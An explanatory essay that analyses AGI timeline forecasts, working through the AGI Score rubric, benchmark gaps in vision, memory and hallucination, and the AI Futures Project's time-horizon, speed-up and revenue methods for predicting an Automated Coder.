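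| Test | What it measures | Pass mark | People | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPACE | Spatial reasoning | 80% | 89% | 71% (GPT-5) |
| SpatialViz-Bench | Mental rotation and folding | 80% | 82% | Far below people |
| MindCube | Layout of a scene from several pictures | 90% | 95% | 60% (GPT-5) |
| VSI-Bench | Layout of a room from a video | 80% | 79% | 68% (June 2026) |
| IntPhys 2 | Whether a video is physically possible | 85% | – | Just above chance (October 2025) |

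The figures don't all come from the same versions of the tests. The SPACE results cover only a subset of that test, and the human result for MindCube, reported by Epoch AI, covers a different selection of questions from the one in the rubric. Epoch AI takes its SpatialViz-Bench results from the benchmark's own paper, so they may leave out the newest models. The VSI-Bench figure is the best listed by Wizwand, a website that collects published results, but there may be a better model whose results nobody has submitted.

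Matching human performance may not be enough to earn a point. The average person would narrowly fail VSI-Bench, and the rubric's point for spatial navigation requires passing both that test and a version of MindCube, so a model that matched people on VSI-Bench wouldn't earn it. Visual reasoning is stricter still, since its two points require scoring above 80% on five separate tests. A model with an independent 80% chance of passing each test would have only a 33% chance of earning the points.

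Other results from 2026 also show a large gap between people and AI models. Wizwand's *Vision Reasoning on Tunnel Vision, BabyVision, and TRACER-Bench* (2026) reports an overall score of 98.3 for people on a group of visual tests, compared with 61.8 for GPT-5.2 and 56.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Understanding the physical world may be the hardest part of vision. Khoja and Hiscott acknowledge that some researchers, including Yann LeCun, think it may need more fundamental advances. They reply that general progress improves many abilities at once, so ordinary engineering could bring large gains on IntPhys 2 too. Their argument gives some reason for hope, but it isn't evidence about this particular ability. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on more than 3,300 pairs of videos and texts that required numerical answers about physics. The models often gave plausible answers with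 the wrong numbers, and relied more on remembered knowledge than on the video. This task is harder than spotting an impossible event, so the results don't settle whether a model would pass the rubric's test, but they suggest that models still had trouble understanding the physical world.

Most of these results predate GPT-6 Astra, whose success with Epoch AI's furniture photographs suggests that its vision may be much better. Someone would need to run Astra on the rubric's tests to find out how many points that improvement adds.

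The working memory score also includes one point for watching a film of up to three hours and answering questions about it. The rubric gives no dataset or pass mark, so no public leaderboard can show whether a model has earned the point. Its examples include *Star Wars* and *Wicked*, and a model could answer some questions about famous films from plot summaries in its training data. Hendrycks and colleagues partly guard against this by including questions that the film doesn't answer. A grader could go further by using a film released after the model was trained.

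Better vision might also add points for reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott mention an engineer who enlarged some ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic, after which models did much worse. They take this as a sign that the models have trouble seeing the puzzles rather than reasoning about them. But the problem may partly be working memory, since a larger grid could give the model more to keep track of.

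### Invented answers

Khoja and Hiscott argue that ordinary engineering can reduce invented answers. They base this on the gap between GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude models on the SimpleQA quiz. If one company has mostly solved a problem, others can probably solve it too.

Since then, models have improved unevenly. Recalling facts and declining to answer when unsure are partly separate abilities. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy yet on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, but still hallucinated more than the leading models. Its overall score was 14 points higher than GPT-5.4's, mostly because it was more accurate.

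In the autumn 2026 tests, the rates of invented answers were 15% for Gemini 4 Argon and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, but these count only the questions that a model couldn't answer correctly. The rubric's 5% is a share of all questions, including those the model gets right. The conversion is

share of all questions with invented answers = (1 − accuracy) × rate of invention when it can't answer

If Argon behaved the same way on SimpleQA and answered 60% of the questions correctly, it would invent answers to 15% of the other 40%, or 6% of all questions, and just miss the pass mark. To pass, Argon would need to answer at least two-thirds of the questions correctly, while Astra would need to answer about 90% correctly. Argon may therefore be close to earning four points that Astra is still far from.

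A model could also pass by replying "I don't know" to everything. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat passing a named test as necessary but not sufficient, so a grader could refuse to give such a model points. But a forecaster has to guess which passes the grader would reject.

### Speed and sound

GPT-5 loses more points for speed than for invented answers, but Khoja and Hiscott give speed only one paragraph. They write that GPT-5 is much faster than people at reading, writing and arithmetic, but slower at some tasks that involve images, sound or using a computer. It also sometimes reasons at length about simple questions. They expect steady progress because companies are always trying to make models faster and cheaper.

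Models made some progress on speed in 2026. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.5 completed the company's benchmarks with about 40% fewer output tokens (the small units of text a model produces) than its predecessor, which usually means less waiting. But those benchmarks are much harder than the rubric's speed tasks, which include saying "beep" whenever the grader says the letter Q. A model could get faster at writing software and still be too slow at the beep task.

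Companies have little commercial reason to work on some of these tasks. Khoja and Hiscott similarly think the gap in sound may exist because large companies have other priorities. They cite Sesame AI, a start-up that makes voice companions, which had far better voice models than the leading companies. This suggests the problem is solvable. But Khoja's forecast requires one released model to have nearly all the abilities, so Sesame's voice, Argon's honesty and Astra's puzzle-solving won't count together unless a company combines them in one model.

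### Long-term memory

Khoja and Hiscott think the most uncertain gap is memory storage, which they also call continual learning. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, they suggest that solving it might involve lasting changes to the model's parameters.

Much of their evidence that a breakthrough may be close comes from the heads of AI companies. In August 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind named memory as a key missing ability, and Sam Altman of OpenAI noted that people want it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic described ways to train a model to learn from the material it is given, and perhaps to update its parameters while it does so. These statements show that companies are interested and have ideas to try, but not that any of the ideas work.

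Google's "sleep" method from October 2026 is better evidence, because it is the kind of mechanism Khoja and Hiscott had in mind. But the model retained languages, while the rubric tests memory for particular experiences. The rubric requires a system to learn a cipher and use it two days later, remember the plot of a 3,000-word story, and recall a list of 10 to 20 words with at least 90% accuracy. If a user mentions their new weight, the system should use it a week later to calculate their body mass index without being reminded.

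At least four of the ten storage points also involve images, sound or video, as in matching faces to names. A model with perfect memory for text but none for anything else could therefore earn about six. It would then score 96% overall only if it earned every other point.

### Tools that count and tools that don't

Some recent improvements help users without adding points, because Hendrycks and colleagues discount certain workarounds.

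| Feature or result | Effect on the AGI Score |
|---|---|
| Searching the web to avoid inventing facts | None, because graders switch search off |
| Searching the web for current affairs | Allowed, and can help earn a culture point |
| Rereading a long record of earlier conversations | None for storage, because graders test it in a new session without tools |
| Storing new information in the model's parameters | Could earn storage points |
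| A high score on ARC-AGI-3 | Suggests the model might earn the adaptation point, but the named test is card sorting |

The last row, adaptation, covers the fastest improvement of 2026 but is worth only one point. The rubric also has no specific rule on whether graders should allow the software that helped GPT-6 Astra get its near-perfect score.

These rules also affect how quickly the gaps are likely to close. If search stops most invented answers and saved notes work well enough as memory, companies have less reason to develop the versions that earn points. The score could then stay below 95% for years after the problems stop bothering users. But if the workarounds fail on long projects, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, companies will have a strong reason to replace them.

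### Combining the probabilities

Several gaps have to close in the same model, so a forecaster has to combine their probabilities. As a made-up example, suppose that vision, working memory, speed and invented answers each have an 80% chance of being solved by the end of 2028, and that memory storage has a 60% chance.

Each of the five gaps will probably close. But if they are independent, the chance that all of them close is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 25%, so at least one will probably remain.

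In practice, the gaps share causes. A faster and more accurate way of handling images and sound would help with vision, working memory and speed. Suppose this advance has an 80% chance of happening and would close all three gaps, none of which would close without it. Each of the three gaps still has an 80% chance of closing, but that 80% is now counted once instead of three times, so the chance that all five gaps close rises to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 38%.

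The chance of closing all five gaps can't be higher than the chance of closing the hardest one, memory, which is 60% here. It would be 60% only if the other four gaps closed whenever the memory gap did.

| How the gaps are related | All five close | Invented answers may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 25% | 31% |
| Vision, working memory and speed share a cause | 38% | 48% |
| The other gaps close whenever memory does | 60% | 60% |

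The last column accounts for the possibility that a model reaches 95% without the four points for invented answers. The same judgements about separate abilities can therefore produce results from 25% to 60%, depending on how the gaps are related and which ones must close. One result is close to Khoja's 50%, but that isn't evidence for his forecast, because other starting numbers would give a different result.

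Shared causes also make a large shortfall more likely. If vision, working memory and speed each have a 20% chance of remaining unsolved, the chance that all three remain unsolved is under 1% when they are independent, but 20% when they all depend on the same advance.

Some gaps may even conflict, as reasoning and speed can when a model thinks for longer.

Khoja could make his forecast easier to assess by publishing one probability that memory storage will be solved and another that the remaining gaps will be closed if it is. If he gave the remaining gaps an 80% chance, his overall 50% would imply a 62.5% chance for memory. Readers who thought 62.5% was too high would then know that they disagreed with him about memory.

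### Who would decide whether the forecast came true?

Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely in the year ending in October 2026, and they appear to have been right. No score has been published for a newer model, but the 2026 results for vision and invented answers make a perfect score very hard to believe. This is weak support for Khoja's forecast, because someone who expected AGI to take decades would have made the same prediction.

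Anyone can grade a model with the rubric, and Khoja doesn't specify whose grade would count. This could decide the outcome, because a model can miss only a few points. Suppose a model in 2028 has full marks for everything except memory storage and remembers users through a built-in feature that saves notes. A grader who accepted the feature might give it six storage points, for a total of 96%. One who considered it an external tool would give it 90%.

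The Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks and Khoja both work according to the paper, is an obvious candidate to do the grading. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* announced a dashboard that tracks progress towards AGI by this definition. The dashboard also ranks models on vision tests covering navigation, intuitive physics and mental visualisation, all of which appear in the rubric. But it ranks them by average score, while the rubric gives points for reaching pass marks, so a model could lead the ranking without earning any new points.

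The centre has the expertise and private puzzles needed for the induction test, but it would be grading a forecast by one of its own researchers, using a definition it helped to write. An independent group could also grade the same model, and both groups could agree on the settings, tools and tests before seeing any results.

### Karpathy's decade

Khoja and Hiscott were partly replying to Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who had recently said that AGI was about a decade away and complained about over-prediction in the industry. They concluded that AGI by their definition would probably come much sooner.

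The two estimates are closer than they seem. A decade from October 2025 ends in 2035, and Khoja gives a 20% chance that no model will pass 95% by the end of 2030. Khoja and Hiscott also acknowledge that Karpathy may mean something different by AGI.

Karpathy soon changed his mind about the state of AI agents. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that he called them "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. This suggests he had underestimated how quickly agents would become useful to programmers, but it isn't a new estimate for AGI.

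Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, finds the evidence of faster progress impressive but less decisive than it first appears. He says models still have trouble with complex real-world tasks, such as running a business. The rubric has no test like this, so a model could score above 95% in 2028, as Khoja thinks it might, and still be unable to do work that Karpathy would expect of AGI.

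Progress on memory could help show sooner which of them is right. A model that can learn a procedure and still follow it a week later, in a new session and without saved notes, would have overcome what Khoja and Hiscott consider the hardest obstacle. If no company has released such a model by the end of 2027, Khoja's 50% for 2028 will be hard to defend, because a model would have one year to gain the memory and nearly all the other missing points.

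## How do timeline forecasters use capability indices?

Forecasters turn a capability index into a date by adding a threshold, a level at which they expect something specific to happen. No score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) marks AGI, so extending its trend of about 14 points a year gives a future score, such as 181 in September 2027, but not a date for AGI. Some forecasters therefore choose a practical consequence of better AI, such as automated programming, and estimate how capable AI must be to bring it about.

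### From an index to an automated programmer

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, takes this approach in its AI Futures Model. The model's main milestone is the Automated Coder, which arrives when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group sets a higher bar for AGI, which must be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

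The model tracks effective compute, which is the computation used in training, adjusted for better software. Each tenfold increase adds a fixed number of ECI points. In August 2026 the group put the current ECI at 161, rising by 15 points a year. To get a date for the Automated Coder, the model also estimates, in three ways, how much effective compute the milestone requires.

| Measure | Trend | Threshold that the forecaster has to choose |
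|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Doubles about every four months | The longest task an Automated Coder must handle |
| Coding speed-up | The gain over working without AI doubles about every five months | How much faster engineers work when AI can do all the coding |
| Revenue | Grows tenfold for every 15 ECI points | The leading AI company's revenue at that point |

### Hours of human work

METR measures time horizons in hours of skilled human work, usually with the model's success rate set at 50% or 80%. An employer can picture a project that takes a programmer a month, but an ECI of 170 doesn't correspond to any particular piece of work.

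The doubling time depends on when the trend starts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives 89 days since 2024, 131 days since 2023 and about 196 days since 2019. Later estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic are about four months.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The median is the date by which he thinks the Automated Coder has a 50% chance of arriving. He had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He had also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

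The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the longest 80% time horizon on 20 April 2026 as 1.5 hours. The dates below show how much each change matters, assuming a working year of 2,000 hours and a doubling time that stays constant.

| Required 80% horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three working years | October 2031 | April 2030 |
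| One working year | January 2031 | October 2029 |

The shorter doubling time brings the date forward by 15 to 18 months, and the lower threshold by 6 to 9 months. So a substantial part of the shift came from a new opinion about what an Automated Coder needs, not from faster progress.

All four dates are later than Kokotajlo's mid-2028 because the AI Futures Model allows the doublings to get faster. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that people disagree strongly about how much faster, and that this can produce vastly different predictions. It is also unsure whether any finite time horizon would be enough.

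In May 2026, METR said measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Getting from 1.5 hours to a working year takes about ten doublings, and the last seven are above 16 hours. Most of the forecast therefore covers a range where nobody has reliably measured the trend.

### How much faster do programmers work?

The group now gives the most weight to coding speed-up, partly because the threshold is easier to estimate. If engineers work twice as fast with AI, the speed-up is 2 and the gain is 1. The group assumes that the gain grows exponentially, so the wait is

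months left = doubling time × log₂((threshold − 1) / (current speed-up − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current speed-up of 2, a threshold of 20, and a doubling time of five months for the gain, which is the speed-up minus 1. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026.

| Estimates | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's | May 2028 |
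| Threshold of 32 instead of 20 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months instead of five | November 2027 |
| Current speed-up of 4 instead of 2 | September 2027 |
| Current speed-up of 1.04 instead of 2 | April 2030 |

Changing the threshold from 20 to 32 moves the date by only four months. The current speed-up affects the date much more, even though it should be easier to determine than a future threshold. The speed-up figure of 4 comes from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, and 1.04 is the low end of a METR study's results, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound.

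Both sources have problems. Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of 1.25 with one model and 4 with another seven months later, but these figures are hard to compare because the first is a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean. People may also overestimate how much AI helps them. METR's result is probably too low, since developers who expected AI to help were less likely to join a study that might make them work without it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that many developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, so timing each task no longer gives a clear measure of productivity.

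### Revenue for each ECI point

The revenue method uses the ECI most directly. Annualised revenue at the leading AI company has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the leading ECI score. If the relationship holds, a company with $40 billion a year would reach $400 billion after another 15 points, or in about a year. Someone who thought an Automated Coder would bring in $4 trillion would expect one after a rise of 30 points from the $40 billion level.

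Revenue also depends on things other than capability, such as prices and how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue tripled in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's grew ninefold in 2025 and more than tripled again in the first quarter of 2026. The ECI's steady rise can't explain such a large difference between two leading companies. The AI Futures Project tries to allow for this by assuming that revenue will grow five- to sevenfold a year instead of tenfold.

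### Do three similar answers make the date more reliable?

The three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but Eli Lifland, another forecaster, had seen the results of the simple speed-up calculation before he settled his estimates for that method.

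The forecasters also adjust the model's results using their own judgement. Brendan Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. He thought this was too confident and lowered it to 60%, partly to allow for obstacles the model might omit.

Their forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible. The group made this explicit only in August 2026, after finding that its authors had interpreted the question differently. The assumption may not hold. Live Science reports that safety concerns led OpenAI to abandon its planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, and that AI executives have called for slower research. If companies slow down, the Automated Coder could arrive well after the forecast date, and the delay wouldn't show that the model was wrong.

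The August update changed the group's forecasts only slightly, and the AI Futures Project had published no newer one by 24 November 2026.

### Progress at 75% of AI 2027's pace

The AI Futures Project also publishes a percentage that compares the speed of real events with the speed of those in AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025. In the scenario, AI fully automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. The percentage is easy to mistake for a measure of progress towards AGI.

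The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) scores each measure so that 100% means keeping up with the scenario and 50% means moving half as fast. For example, in the scenario a leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after the scenario was published. OpenAI had reached that figure by October, after about six months, so progress on this measure was about a third of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. Across all the categories, progress in 2025 was about 65% of the predicted pace.

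In the scenario, the move from automated coding to superintelligence begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin about 32 months after publication (21 / 0.65), in December 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moved the start to mid-2028.

A pace of 65% describes how fast AI is progressing, not how close it is to AGI. A train running at 65% of its planned speed could be ten minutes or ten hours from its destination. The pace can also fall while AI keeps improving, or exceed 100% long before AGI arrives. It isn't comparable to Thompson's 99%, which describes how far AI has come toward AGI.

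The pace also depends on how the graders combine the predictions. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first to keep that subject from dominating. This gave 58% to 66%, depending on the kind of average. Treating all 15 equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In the simple calendar calculation, raising the pace from 58% to 84% moves the start from April 2028 to May 2027.

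Changing the baseline can matter just as much. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 104% of the pace of one central trajectory from the AI Futures Project's April 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace of the curve the group had originally published, which contained an error. The group had also overestimated AI's effect on software research at the starting point. It told a reader that its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. The score for this measure was therefore very low, even though the group thought there had been significant progress during the year.

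By August 2026 the overall pace was 70% to 90%, but the group had changed what it was grading, so this doesn't show that AI had sped up. It dropped some old predictions, including those about benchmark scores in mid-2025. One of these was that AI would score 85% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, when the best actual score was 74.5%.

Kokotajlo calculates that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress runs at 75% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and in early 2028 if it runs at 60%. He counts this as further support for his forecast. But Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing it. Stretching that timeline to fit recent events adds new evidence but keeps his original judgement about how many steps remain.

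### Forecasts that move the other way

AGI forecasts haven't closely followed the ECI. If everyone tied AGI to a fixed ECI score, forecast dates would move earlier whenever the index rose faster than expected. The leading ECI score rose from 150 to 162.5 between August 2025 and June 2026. Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast for "weakly general AI" on the forecasting platform Metaculus moved from April 2027 to August 2028, so the expected wait grew from 20 months to 25.

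This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because a steady rise in the ECI is a reason to bring a date forward only if forecasters had expected a slower rise. The Metaculus question also requires one system to pass several specific tests, including a Turing test and an old Atari game, which may have little to do with what raises the ECI. Forecasters could have seen the ECI rise as expected and still decided that those tests would take longer to pass.

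The Forecasting Research Institute got a much later date when it surveyed AI experts in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the survey's panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave a median of 2047.

The 2050 median assumes that AGI arrives this century, so it is earlier than the unconditional median. Someone who held both median views would give AGI only a 40% chance by 2050, half of 80%. The same person gives a 75% chance by 2065 under that assumption, or 60% without it. Interpolating between those dates puts the unconditional chance at 50% in about 2057.

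The institute's definition is one reason for the late date. AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. According to Live Science, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman suggested at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that people might later regard it as the model that brought AGI, so he evidently has a lower standard.

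The experts also expected slower progress on benchmarks than recent trends imply. Their median date for an 80% time horizon of eight hours was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. While the survey was under way, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, which had a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would reach eight hours before the end of 2026. The forecasters may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but it would have to be very sharp to match their dates.

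Experts had already been too cautious about another benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro, which tests programming. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on the benchmark's hard problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and the institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader pointed out that 33% meant solving just five of 15 problems, and that earlier models had between them already solved three. The experts were still wrong about the score, but with so few problems, the score exaggerates how much the models improved.

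These errors are some reason to expect AGI sooner than the experts do, but we can't simply subtract them from 2050. An expert may expect high scores and still think they are weak evidence of whether AI can do a whole job. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* identifies this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. If the ECI rose faster than Erdil expected, he could reasonably change his forecast for next year's ECI much more than his forecast for AGI.

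### Which forecasts have a track record?

When forecasters predict benchmark scores a year ahead, others can check how accurate they were. In an AI Digest survey, 421 people forecast the best results AI would achieve by the end of 2025.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research, with human experts at 1 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
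| SWE-bench Verified: programming | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasts were very good for two benchmarks and reasonable for most of the others, but much too low for revenue. This matters for the AI Futures Project's revenue method because forecasters can be right about capability and still be badly wrong about the revenue it produces.

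Epoch AI also compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups predicted benchmark results about equally well, so the accuracy of those predictions didn't show whose AGI date was better.

Unlike the 2025 survey, the 2026 survey included a question about the ECI. A matching prediction market, Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026*, put the median at about 174 in April. Extending Epoch AI's trend line gives about 170 for the end of the year. If no model beats GPT-6 Astra's 167, the result will fall in a range that the market gave an 18% chance. Anyone will be able to check these forecasts in January 2027, though a change in Epoch AI's method could require an adjustment.

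Time horizons are harder to forecast and may be harder to check. In January 2026, the forecaster who wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again* predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but she went higher because recent progress might have been faster. She writes in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that the forecast already looked clearly too low by early March. But METR can't reliably measure time horizons as long as 24 hours, so it may be impossible to say how much too low it was.

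Broader one-year predictions about AI also have a mixed record. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong.

Forecasts of AGI have no comparable record. Most of the dates are still in the future, and people disagree about whether AGI has already arrived, so forecasters can compare an old forecast only with their current opinion. Lifland did this in August 2026. An earlier model had predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, while his own median had been 2030. He now thought 2030 looked more accurate, though neither date had arrived.

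More data won't necessarily narrow the range either. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of results would reduce the uncertainty about the Automated Coder, and the group replied that it should on average. But if progress were slow, the group might become less certain, because the remaining possibilities would be spread over more years.

The Automated Coder milestone should be easier to check than AGI because it concerns one kind of work and many forecasts expect it soon. But its definition depends on which a company would keep if it had to choose between its engineers and its AI. Companies can keep both, so even in mid-2028 someone may have to judge whether the milestone has been reached.
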